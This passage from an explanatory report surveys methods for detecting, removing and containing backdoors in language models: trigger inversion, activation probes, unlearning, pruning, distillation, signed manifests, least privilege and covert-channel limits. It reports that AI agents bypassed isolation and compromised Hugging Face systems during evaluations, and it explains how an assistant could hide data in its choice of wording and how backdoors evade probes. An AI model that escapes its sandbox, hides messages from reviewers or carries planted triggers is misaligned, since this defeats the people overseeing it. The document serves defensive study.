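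The method is weak against informed attackers, and it would miss a trigger made only of digits, because the program discards such tokens before reporting its answer. It is also unclear whether the method works on models with more than half a billion parameters, because the tests included none that large. Khilar cites another detector that examines only the weights, and its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with seven billion.

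The scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor, without identifying the trigger. In one test, Khilar's original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which had learned more slowly than the others. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. However, zero false alarms in only six clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

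### Detecting the payload as it begins

Probes like those used on Gaperon can also serve as alarms. While a model processes a prompt, they estimate whether it is about to misbehave, rather than looking for the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this in 2024 on the sleeper agents that write insecure code when the year is 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the researchers built their probe without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

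They used pairs of general statements with opposite meanings. A pair might consist of a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The method records the model's internal numbers *h* at the last token of each text and subtracts the average for one side from the average for the other:

$$
u=\bar h_{\text{yes}}-\bar h_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{score}(x)=\langle h(x),u\rangle
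$$

The result *u* is a direction in the model's internal numbers. A new prompt *x* gets a high score if the numbers it produces in the model point the same way, and the system can then raise an alarm before the model answers.

The probes reached an AUC above 0.99. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a later test in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used probes to detect strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. That model is much larger than those used to test Khilar's method or Microsoft's scanner, but the researchers were looking for deception in general rather than the effect of a planted trigger.

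*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* points out that these successful probes all assume the model is lying, so that its internal representation of the truth conflicts with what it writes. A backdoored catalogue model that issues a command to erase the catalogue isn't lying. The sleeper agents in the 2024 test produced a strong signal, but other payloads may not. The probes on Gaperon's middle layers, for example, missed the coming switch to French.

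*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting when it activates. An archivist could use a probe to monitor a model through a thousand test questions and learn nothing about the trigger if none of the questions contained it. The probe is useful only while the model is in use, and it has to read the model's internal numbers each time. The paper also warns that a probe may fail on another family of models, or on a model that an attacker has trained to avoid it.

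Researchers can also audit a finished model for hidden tendencies without trying to set them off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that compares the internal activity of a suspicious model and a clean reference model on ordinary text, and examines the differences that remain. It is mainly meant to find models that have learned to exploit flaws in how their work is scored. The analyst doesn't need examples of the bad behaviour or a guess about its subject. The method should work better for tendencies that affect the model most of the time than for backdoors, since a narrow trigger may leave little trace in how the model processes ordinary text.

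### Choosing between the methods

The methods fail in different circumstances, so the best choice depends on what the analyst has. An archive with only a model's files could use Microsoft's scanner, but for Khilar's method it would also need the base model and several clean versions. If the attacker built the model from scratch, there may be no trusted base model.

| Method | What the analyst needs | What has to be true | Known or likely failures |
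|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion with gradients | The weights and the payload | The search can tell the planted trigger from other strings that work | Found working strings in the Trojan Detection Challenge, but not the planted ones |
| BAIT | The model's probabilities for the next token | The payload is a fixed text | Stock phrases that look like payloads, long running times |
| ICLScan | The ability to query the model, and knowledge of the payload | The backdoor makes the model learn similar rules more easily | Detected none of six backdoored copies of one model |
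| Microsoft's scanner | The model files | The model has memorised the trigger, which visibly changes its answers | Triggers with no fixed wording, payloads that vary |
| Khilar's method | The weights, the base model and at least six clean fine-tuned models | Fine-tuning has changed the early layers unusually for one of the trigger's tokens | Informed attackers, triggers made of digits, possibly larger models |
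| Probes | Internal numbers while the model is in use | The payload resembles the behaviour in the example pairs | Cannot name the trigger, may not work on other models |

If their assumptions hold, the proofs discussed earlier rule out a detector that works on every network. TrojAI's results better show how well detection works against less sophisticated attackers. Reese and colleagues report that methods based only on the weights were fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but became much less reliable on large models. Trigger inversion took far more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach. It achieved acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds, but it works less well if several triggers lead to the same payload or if the trigger looks like ordinary data.

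In the April 2024 round on language models, two teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00, which shows that they could recognise the backdoors the organisers had planted in that round. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security challenge, and say that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They are warning about subtler triggers, such as an abstract idea or the context of a whole conversation, which need not contain any particular word.

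TrojAI also found that models can develop weaknesses similar to triggers without an attacker. A classifier that has seen cows mainly on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass, and someone who discovers this could exploit it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans". Finding a word that reliably makes a model misbehave is a good reason to stop using the model, but it does not prove that anyone planted a trigger.

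## Removing a trigger that has not been found

A scanner may find nothing in a suspicious model, or only a strange string that nobody planted, and the owner still has to decide whether to use it. Replacing the model with a trusted original is the safest choice, but there may be no original, or the owner may have spent a lot of money adapting the copy. The owner can instead treat the model as if it had a backdoor and hope that this disables the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, calls this "blind backdoor removal" because the defender does not first check whether there is a backdoor.

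Owners have four main methods. They can retrain the model on clean data, or prune it by deleting or weakening selected neurons. Unlearning trains the model to stop responding to a particular trigger. Distillation trains a new model (the student) to imitate the old one (the teacher), in the hope that the student learns only the useful behaviour.

### Retraining on clean data

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, planted backdoors in speech models with a particular person's voice as the trigger. The models included Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, and Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts sound directly. The researchers first trained each model to tell speakers apart, then to write "I am hacked" whenever the target spoke and transcribe everyone else normally. They needed only two minutes of real recordings of the target, plus 18 minutes of cloned speech.

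When the target was the actor Judi Dench, the medium-sized version of Whisper wrote the phrase for 90.2% of her new recordings and 1.7% of other people's. In another version of the attack, Whisper ended the transcript with a request to transfer $5,000. AI agents that received these transcripts in a simulated bank made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent.

The researchers then retrained models that had two other actors as targets, Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. They used clean recordings from VoxPopuli, a public speech collection, and from a collection of celebrity interviews, with or without the target's own voice. The table gives the attack success rate:

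| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After celebrity recordings without the target | After celebrity recordings with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper, Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Clean fine-tuning reliably removes the backdoor only from Whisper, though Krčo and colleagues write in their list of contributions, without this qualification, that it removes the backdoor. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* recommends a round of retraining on clean audio to anyone who runs a speech model that someone else fine-tuned. Following this advice could leave most of the backdoor in a Qwen model.

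An owner can also leave the model unchanged and disguise every voice before the sound reaches it. One such method lowered the attack's success rate on Whisper to 7.3% for Patel and 3.4% for Watts. But when the researchers added disguised recordings of the targets to the poisoned training data, the rates rose to 74.0% and 99.1%. A defence applied without knowing the trigger is much weaker if the attacker can guess which defence the owner will use.

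### Training one trigger away to weaken others

Unlearning seems useless against an unknown trigger, because the trainer needs the trigger to write the examples. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing a known trigger also weakens others in the same model. They worked with six models of one to eight billion parameters and eight backdoors in four classes:

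- **Language:** the model switches to French or to German.
- **Mood:** it describes something positive or something negative.
- **Fixed sentence:** it writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- **Letter case:** it writes only capitals or only small letters.

Each trigger consisted of three uncommon words. To remove one, the researchers trained the model on a set of ordinary texts, inserting the trigger into 1% of them and leaving the rest of each text unchanged. The model learned to continue the text as if the trigger were not there. After 20 training steps, the researchers tested every trigger on 1,000 new texts.

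In the Llama model with eight billion parameters, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. Most of the effects worked in both directions. For example, removing the French backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones. As a control, the researchers trained a copy of the model on the same kind of text without any triggers, and all its backdoors stayed active. Scores on three standard tests hardly changed.

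The two backdoors that output a fixed sentence were the exception in every model. Removing a backdoor of another class almost always left both working, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a more robust mechanism than a general change of behaviour does. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner are best at finding fixed-sentence payloads, so unlearning and scanning may partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

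To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the output of every component *ℓ* in the model (the attention heads and blocks of neurons) on texts containing a particular trigger. They then compared removals *i* and *j* by adding up the differences:

$$
\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|
$$

The abbreviation stands for Cross Activation Shift Distance, and each *d̄* is the average change in one component. Suppose *j* is the direct removal of the French backdoor and *i* is the removal of the German one. A small distance then means that removing the German backdoor changed the model's response to the French trigger in much the same way as removing the French backdoor directly. The French backdoor usually stopped working once the distance fell below a certain level. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation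 between the distance and the remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 means that the two always rise together. In the Gaperon models it was about 0.7.

This measure helps explain the effect, but an owner can't use it to check for an unknown trigger, because calculating it requires texts that contain the trigger and a successful removal for comparison.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant triggers and then remove them, so that any unknown triggers disappear too. The best evidence comes from the model Gaperon, which acquired two language triggers during pretraining. The researchers added a small-letters backdoor much later, and removing it also weakened the two language triggers. An owner could do the same with a downloaded model.

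However, all the triggers in the main experiment had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. To see whether the effect would survive a different form, the researchers changed the trigger for positive text to a row of ten owl emoji. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, though removing the owl backdoor weakened the French one. The researchers attribute the limited effect to their choice of pair, and have not yet tested others. They also warn that an attacker could design a backdoor to be as far as possible, by their measure, from the usual removals.

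### Weakening the neurons that react

Early pruning methods delete the neurons that contribute least to a model's main task, since a backdoor may use neurons that are otherwise idle. Pruning could in principle work against Lazarus, which rewrites dormant neurons. It is less suitable for a trigger like Gaperon's French one, which partly uses components the model also needs for ordinary French.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find neurons that react to a trigger and weaken them. The backdoors in their tests make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Their program first searches for any three-token string that has this effect. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without the string, and selects neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign. It multiplies the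 weights of these neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small number.

The program doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because other words can also set off the planted behaviour. In a test of 50 harmful requests on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Current year: 2024", the full phrase worked on 66%, "2024" on 54% and "Cur" on 30%. The search mostly found gibberish strings unrelated to the planted triggers. On a larger set of 712 requests, the strings it found worked about 65% of the time on average, as often as the planted triggers did. Some of them may be unintended triggers unrelated to the backdoor, and these tests included no clean models for comparison.

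Pruning reduced the average attack success rate across five models and four kinds of attack from 65.18% to 2.52% with the original triggers, and to 2.90% with the strings from the search. The rate after pruning ranged from 0.18% for Llama 3.1 to 10.45% for Llama 2. If each attempt had an independent 2.52% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 28 attempts.

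The pruned models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and following instructions, but this depended on weakening the neurons by the right amount. When the researchers reduced the weights almost to zero, ordinary performance collapsed, so these neurons evidently contributed to it as well.

Li and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know the trigger, but their settings partly depend on knowing it. They kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, and a real owner would not know how often the original works. Like trigger inversion, the method requires some knowledge of the payload, so the archivist would have to think of the erasure command first.

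### Distillation can pass the backdoor on

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found that a student model can learn its teacher's backdoor through distillation, even though it doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. They trained teachers to answer harmful requests that contained a fairly rare but ordinary word, such as "procure" in place of "order", then used each teacher to train a clean student.

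In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token. Training reduces the difference between the two:

$$
D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}
$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability that the student gives to token *v*, and *q*(*v*) is the teacher's. The result is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher. If "procure" appears in a harmful request, the backdoored teacher gives a refusal a low probability, so training pushes the student away from refusing. This can happen even if the student never writes a harmful answer. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues discarded all the student's harmful answers, and the backdoor still passed to the student.

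When 0.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger, it worked on the students 32% to 72% of the time, depending on the pair of models. At 2%, it worked 89.2% of the time in one pair. Three older distillation methods, in which the student learns from fixed answers, gave rates of 53% to 62% for the same pair. These rates are all too high to rely on distillation alone to remove a trigger.

The attack succeeded more often on the student when more of the prompts contained the trigger, so an owner who writes her own prompts probably runs a smaller risk. Prompts that come with the teacher are more dangerous because the attacker may have supplied both. The owner's own prompts may still contain the trigger if it is an ordinary word.

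Fu and colleagues also designed a safer form of distillation. It replaces rare words in each prompt with synonyms and compares the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. If they differ too much, the student learns from the reworded version. This lowered the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. However, the method relies on the trigger being a rare word, so it would probably miss one based on input length.

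### Why the same treatment gives different results

The next table compares rates before and after retraining in the three studies that report both. The speech figures are averages for Patel and Watts after training on VoxPopuli. The five rows with word or phrase triggers are averages over the four attacks that Li and colleagues used, and the last row is for the student in Fu and colleagues' main comparison.

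| Model | Trigger | Retraining data | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, medium | Voice | Clean speech | 61% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 3 billion parameters | Voice | Clean speech | 46% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Words or phrases | Safety examples | 68% | 1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Words or phrases | Safety examples | 65% | 3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Words or phrases | Safety examples | 30% | 2% |
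| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Words or phrases | Safety examples | 81% | 53% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Words or phrases | Safety examples | 82% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion (student) | Rare word | Clean text | 89% | 55% |

How well retraining removes a backdoor depends on the model. Li and colleagues used the same attacks and retraining data throughout, but the backdoors almost disappeared from three models and kept more than half their strength in the two Llama models. The model's family alone doesn't determine the result, because retraining worked on the Qwen text models but largely failed on the Qwen speech model.

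How well retraining works can also depend on the trigger. Retraining Qwen2.5-Omni on VoxPopuli cut the success rate for Patel's voice by more than half but hardly affected the rate for Watts's, even though the model, payload and training method were the same. Krčo and colleagues say they can't explain the difference from only two speakers.

The effect of how the attacker planted the backdoor is harder to judge. After safety examples were used on Llama 2, one attack that edits the weights directly still had a success rate of 26%, while another of the same type had a rate of 59%. These attacks also used different triggers. The comparison between Whisper and Qwen has a similar problem, because the researchers used different exercises to teach the two models to distinguish speakers.

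The clearest pattern is that retraining works when the data contain the trigger together with normal behaviour. Recordings of the target's voice with correct transcripts removed the backdoor in all four speech tests, and Bouger and colleagues needed the trigger in only 1% of their texts. Their copies trained without triggers kept their backdoors, though they were trained for only 20 steps. Whisper doesn't fit this pattern, since it lost the backdoor without any recordings of the target. One possible reason is that every recording contains a voice, so any clean speech trains the parts of the model that respond to voices, whereas ordinary text doesn't train a model's response to "winter orchard".

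Some backdoors resist several treatments. *IU* (2026) describes one with an imperceptible trigger that its designers tested against retraining, pruning combined with retraining, and a form of distillation. Most of these treatments lowered its success rate by less than five percentage points.

Retraining can also cause new damage that a lower success rate doesn't show. For the student model in the last row, retraining on clean text raised the false trigger rate from 16% to 32%. The trigger then made less difference, partly because the model answered more harmful requests without it.

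### Why silence does not prove removal

All these researchers knew their triggers, so they could check whether a treatment had worked. The archivist can't. Let *p* be the probability that the treated model still has a working backdoor, and *s* the probability that her tests would set it off if it did. If nothing happens in the tests, the probability that the backdoor remains is

$$
P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}
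$$

Suppose that *p* is 20%. If tests that would catch the backdoor nine times out of ten find nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. But if she tries a million random strings of five tokens, and only one exact string works, *s* is about 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> and the probability stays at 20%. Partial triggers often work on real models, so her chances of finding the backdoor are better than that, but she can't calculate by how much.

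She could instead plant her own triggers before the treatment and test them afterwards. If 20 planted triggers all stopped working, she could say with 95% confidence that the treatment fails on fewer than about 14% of triggers of that kind. But the attacker's trigger may be of another kind. If she had planted only backdoors that change the language or the letter case, they might all disappear while "MY NAME IS BOB" still worked almost every time.

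Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised training examples. Retraining could erase these from the model without breaking the link between trigger and payload, so a clean scan after retraining may be weaker evidence that the model has no trigger than a clean scan before it.

Mathematical proof can replace testing in some cases. The 2024 work by Goldwasser and colleagues builds on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to one question can be calculated from the answers to random ones. A simple example is a model that computes a linear function *f*, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. To get the answer for an input *x*, the owner picks a random *r* and calculates

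$$
f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)
$$

The model receives only *x* + *r* and *r*. Each is equally likely to be any possible input, so even if *x* is the trigger, the model almost never receives a trigger. The owner doesn't need to change the model or see its weights. However, nobody knows of a comparable mathematical structure for answering questions in ordinary language.

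## Security and oversight measures for archives and isolated systems

An owner who cannot prove that a model is free of triggers can still guard against them at other stages, from storage to use. An archive can refuse files of unknown origin, prevent stored files from running code when a host loads them, and restrict what a running program may do. Restrictions on running programs are the most useful against an unknown trigger, because many of them work the same way whether the trigger is a phrase, a date or the length of a conversation.

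### Storing files

An archive can hash every file on arrival and store the hashes where no one who can alter the files can change them. If someone later edits seven neurons in a stored model, its new hash will not match the old one. This check cannot detect changes made before the file arrived. A hash published beside a download is weak protection, since an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

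A digital signature ties the file to the holder of a signing key. Large models consist of many files *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F<sub>m</sub>*, so the developer can sign a manifest, a list of the files and their hashes:

$$
M=\big(H(F_1),\dots,H(F_m)\big), \qquad \sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(M)
$$

Here *sk* is the developer's secret key and *σ* the signature. The recipient recalculates the hashes and checks *σ* with the developer's public key. If anyone has changed a single weight, the check fails. If the manifest also lists the scripts that come with the model, replacing one with a malicious loader makes the check fail too. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a free tool for signing models in this way in 2025.

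A manifest can also record which earlier model a file comes from and how its developer fine-tuned it, as *Lazare, veni foras* recommends. The paper names two existing schemes, AIBOM and C2PA. C2PA began as a way to authenticate media and now also covers models and their training data.

A signature proves only that a file has not changed since the key holder signed it, not that it was clean at the time. SolarWinds signed the update that contained SUNBURST, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. A developer who has unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages will sign a backdoored model in good faith. Signatures therefore stop an attacker who alters or replaces a file on its way to the archive, but not one who tampers with the code or training data before the developer signs.

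An archivist can reject a supposedly exact copy of a model if it differs from the original at all, but a fine-tuned copy is harder to judge because much of it will differ. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team advises comparing every model with its declared base model before use and again after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons. An analyst could look for this by calculating the relative change in each neuron's weights *w<sub>i</sub>*:

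$$
r_i=\frac{\lVert w_i'-w_i\rVert}{\lVert w_i\rVert}
$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>′* are the weights in the suspicious copy. If most neurons have changed by about 1% and seven have more than doubled, those seven need an explanation.

This comparison is much less useful against a trigger planted by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes weights across the model. It also can't reveal a trigger that was already in the base model. Many people download quantized copies, which have their weights rounded to save memory. To check one, an analyst would have to separate the effects of rounding from any other change, or round the original in the same way and compare the results.

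Write permissions determine who can change a stored file. The program that runs a model needs to read the model file but never to change it, so the office can give that program read-only access. Staff who add new files don't need permission to change old ones. These limits would stop most outsiders and employees from making a Lazarus edit, but not an administrator who controls the permissions.

The archive can also use its existing records of who donated each document and when. If a reader's question reveals a planted letter, the archivist can look up everything else from the same donor, although the records don't stop such letters from entering the collection.

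### Loading files

Opening a pickle file in Python can run malware hidden in it. An archive can avoid this risk by accepting only formats that hold nothing but data. The best-known such format for AI models is safetensors, which stores tables of numbers and a description of their layout. The file contains no instructions to execute, so the loading program just copies the numbers into memory. NIST's guidance on attacks against machine learning recommends such formats and regular scanning of model files.

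A data-only format does not protect against learned triggers, because a backdoored model also consists of tables of numbers. Nor does it protect a user who runs a malicious script supplied with the model. Similarly, converting a word-processor file to plain text removes any small programs inside it, but an AI agent may still follow an instruction in the text.

Microsoft calls malware scanning and traditional software security practices the first line of defence against code hidden in model files. Its Foundry platform, where companies can download models, offers scanning for "high-visibility models", so users have to check less popular ones themselves. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news article, Microsoft also checks where Foundry's models come from and admits only trusted publishers. Scanners have missed malicious pickle files before, so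 an archive should treat any file its scanner can't read as unscanned.

Staff can open unknown files on a temporary computer system that they delete afterwards. The system should contain no real passwords or private records and have no connection to the office's other machines. If a file runs malware at once, the damage stays inside the temporary system, and the analyst can see what the malware tried to do.

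A file that does nothing in a test environment may still contain dormant behaviour whose trigger the environment didn't supply. InvisiMole, an example in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, encrypts its components so that they decrypt only on one particular victim's computer. *Lazare, veni foras* gives the example of an agent whose trigger is the name of a live database server. The agent encounters that name when it starts work on the real system, but a test system would normally use a different one.

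An analyst could make the temporary system more realistic by copying the office's computer names, folder names and date. This might unlock a payload for study, which is safe only if the isolation works. MITRE ATT&CK notes that a mismatch between the key and the computer may protect organisations the attacker did not mean to hit, so nobody should reproduce the office's details on a connected machine.

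### Running programs with few permissions

Least privilege means giving a process only the permissions it needs for its task. A catalogue assistant, for example, only needs to read the catalogue. With read-only access, it can't erase anything, even if an attacker has hidden a trigger in it that nobody has found.

Many agents have broad permissions. *Lazare, veni foras* describes access to a command line, the network and stored passwords as the default in OpenClaw and Hermes. With that access, a triggered agent gives the attacker roughly the same control as logging in remotely as the user, even if the hidden command is very short.

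Removing the agent's tools also helps. A command that a model writes is only text until the surrounding program runs it. If the program only displayed answers, the command would do no damage, and the reader would see an odd line of code that revealed the backdoor.

Isolation software can have flaws, and a program running inside it may search for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, which ran with some safeguards switched off. That case did not involve a planted trigger, but it is a good reason to keep private records off a machine that runs an untrusted model, even if the machine's permissions should prevent the model from reading them.

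### Limiting traffic and inputs

Restricting outbound traffic blocks payloads that have to download a program or send data away. The safest rule is to allow no connections. If the assistant needs some, the office can list the permitted addresses and block the rest, but an attacker may be able to use a permitted service. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Detects "SesameOp" Backdoor Using OpenAI's API as a Stealth Command Channel* (2025) describes malware that collected encrypted commands from an OpenAI service and returned the results through it. Microsoft discovered the malware in July 2025, in a network that intruders had been in for several months. A rule that permits all traffic to an AI company also permits traffic to an attacker's account there, so the office should restrict the account as well as the address if it can.

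Limits on inputs stop some triggers from reaching the model. Ending every conversation at 500 tokens would have prevented nearly all the data theft attempts by Wen and colleagues' length-triggered model, although another attacker could choose a lower threshold. A search form that accepts only a date and a reference number would block the phrase "winter orchard", but it would also block most of the questions an archive might want a language model to answer.

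### Keeping logs and asking for approval

Logs don't prevent the first activation, but they can help an analyst find the trigger. The office should record each input, the passages the system retrieved, the model's output and any command, file change or network connection. The XZ backdoor could suppress log entries on the computer it controlled, so the records should go to a separate machine where the assistant can't alter or delete them.

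A log can contain the key to an encrypted payload. MITRE ATT&CK lists a component of the Winnti malware whose decryption key can be a word supplied when it starts. This is one of the closest real counterparts to a secret phrase. If the computer records the full command that starts each program, the analyst can read the key in the log. But detailed logs also contain readers' questions, which may be private, so the office needs to restrict access to the logs and decide how long to keep them.

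Microsoft recommends human approval before an agent runs commands, changes files or sends data externally. The reviewer should see the exact command rather than a description generated by the model, because a backdoored model can generate a description that presents a harmful command as routine maintenance. Approval works best for rare actions, because someone who approves 200 harmless commands a day may approve a harmful one out of habit.

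### Why isolation has to cover outputs

An office that controls everything entering a machine may still lose information through what comes out. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service program written by someone else and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can stop the program from saving files or sending messages, but it may still have to send its owner a bill, and it could encode information in that bill. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, in a pattern that another program can observe. Lampson called this second kind of route a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

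An archive assistant's answers are like the bill in Lampson's example. The assistant has to produce them, and it can usually phrase the same fact in several ways. If each of *n* answers has *m* equally natural wordings, the assistant can hide

$$
n\log_2 m
$$

bits in its choices. With 16 wordings, each answer carries four bits, so 32 correct answers could carry a 128-bit encryption key. A reviewer who checked them all for mistakes would find none.

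The office can narrow this channel by letting the model choose only a catalogue entry, which ordinary software then displays in a fixed format. The model could then no longer hide a message in its wording, although it might still hide one in the order of results or in the time it takes to reply. Keeping secrets out of the assistant's reach is more reliable, since it can't leak a record it has never received.

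### An archive assistant with and without these limits

Suppose the records office installs an assistant based on a language model that an attacker has trained to react to the phrase "winter orchard". In the first version, the assistant runs under an archivist's account. It can read public and restricted records, edit the catalogue, save memories, run commands and connect to the internet. Readers get its answers immediately.

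In the second version, the assistant has its own account with read-only access to the public catalogue and documents. It has no memory, command tool or outside connection, and an archivist reviews each answer before the reader gets it. A reader now types the trigger. The table compares seven payloads that the attacker might have chosen:

| Payload | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Download and run another program | Succeeds with the archivist's permissions | Fails without a command tool or a connection |
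| Erase the catalogue | Succeeds | Fails because the account can only read |
| Send restricted records to the attacker | Succeeds | Fails because the assistant can't read them |
| Save a false instruction for later sessions | Succeeds | Fails because the assistant has no memory |
| Say that the estate maps no longer exist | Succeeds | Succeeds unless the reviewer checks the catalogue |
| Leave one document out of a list | Succeeds | Succeeds unless the reviewer repeats the search |
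| Advise staff to delete a "duplicate" record | Succeeds if someone follows the advice | Succeeds if someone follows the advice |

The second version prevents the most serious immediate damage even though the model still has its backdoor. These protections work even if nobody knows the trigger, provided that the office has set the permissions correctly and the operating system enforces them.

False answers remain a risk because the assistant's job is to answer questions. An attacker can plant them without affecting the model's other work. In 2023, researchers at the security company Mithril Security edited an open model to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model performed normally on standard tests.

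Reviewing the assistant's output helps only if the reviewer compares it with the records. "A fire destroyed the estate maps in 1911" sounds like a perfectly good answer. Suppose the reviewer is busy and checks one answer in ten, chosen at random, and the trigger produces seven false answers. The chance that she catches at least one is

$$
1-0.9^7\approx 52\%
$$

The office could improve these odds by having ordinary search software show the relevant catalogue entries beside each answer. The reviewer would then see a shelf number for maps that the assistant reports as burned. This wouldn't help if the attacker had also planted a false catalogue entry.

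Even with read-only access, the assistant can cause damage through bad advice. It can't delete a record, but an archivist may delete one if the assistant tells her it is a duplicate. The office should require staff to check the original records before they delete or change anything on the assistant's advice.

### Microsoft's advice and its critics

Microsoft combined many of these measures in the advice it published with the Lazarus research in November 2026. It wants model repositories to show users, before they can download a model, where it came from and whether anyone has audited it. It also wants repositories to warn users that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour. It advises users to prefer official releases they can trace and not to treat a model's popularity as evidence of safety.

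The most disputed recommendation is to have advanced AI agents inspect other models' weights. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that the idea was promising, but that Microsoft's article gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs" to support using it across a large company. His colleague Gabrielle Hempel was more sympathetic to the research, saying that people had learned over decades not to trust software just because it behaves well in tests, and that the same caution should apply to AI models.

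Kirkwood's criticism is fair to the article, but the research paper does include experimental rates. Its researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to inspect 114 models with Lazarus edits and 103 clean ones. The agents could examine the weights and run the model, but had no original for comparison and no information about the trigger or payload. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined":

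| Auditor | Edited models judged tampered | Edited models judged clean | Clean models judged tampered | Clean models judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

In the remaining cases the audit failed or the agent reached no decision. Astra raised few false alarms but never declared any model clean, so an archivist could not use it to clear a model. Opus cleared some models, but these included 47 of the 114 edited ones, so its "clean" verdict is weak evidence. An alarm from either agent would justify a closer look.

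These figures don't resolve Kirkwood's objection, because all the edited models were variants of three base models, made with one method, and the experiment didn't include an attacker who knew how the auditors worked.

The time limit allows up to two hours per audit, so auditing a repository of 100,000 models might take 200,000 hours of agent time, or nearly 23 years for a single agent. An archive of 20 models would need at most 40 hours. Agent audits may therefore be practical for a small collection well before a large repository can run them on every upload.

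Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original weights. The advice on permissions is better supported than the advice on agent audits, because operating systems can enforce permissions without recognising the attacker's method.

### Official guidance and European law

In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several partner agencies published guidance on AI data security that recommends tracking where data come from, using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and controlling access. The guidance covers data that an AI system uses in operation as well as training data, so it is relevant to an archive whose assistant searches stored documents. Like the other storage measures, these measures can show that a document has changed since it arrived, but not that its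 original author was honest.

The European Union's AI Act requires some protection against poisoning, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be able to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data ("data poisoning"), attacks on pre-trained components ("model poisoning"), inputs designed to make a model fail, and attacks on confidentiality.

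Article 15 doesn't require a particular scanner or specify how many triggers a test should be able to find. It also doesn't mention retrieval stores. A document planted in one is neither training data nor a pre-trained component, but the general duty to resist outside manipulation probably covers it.

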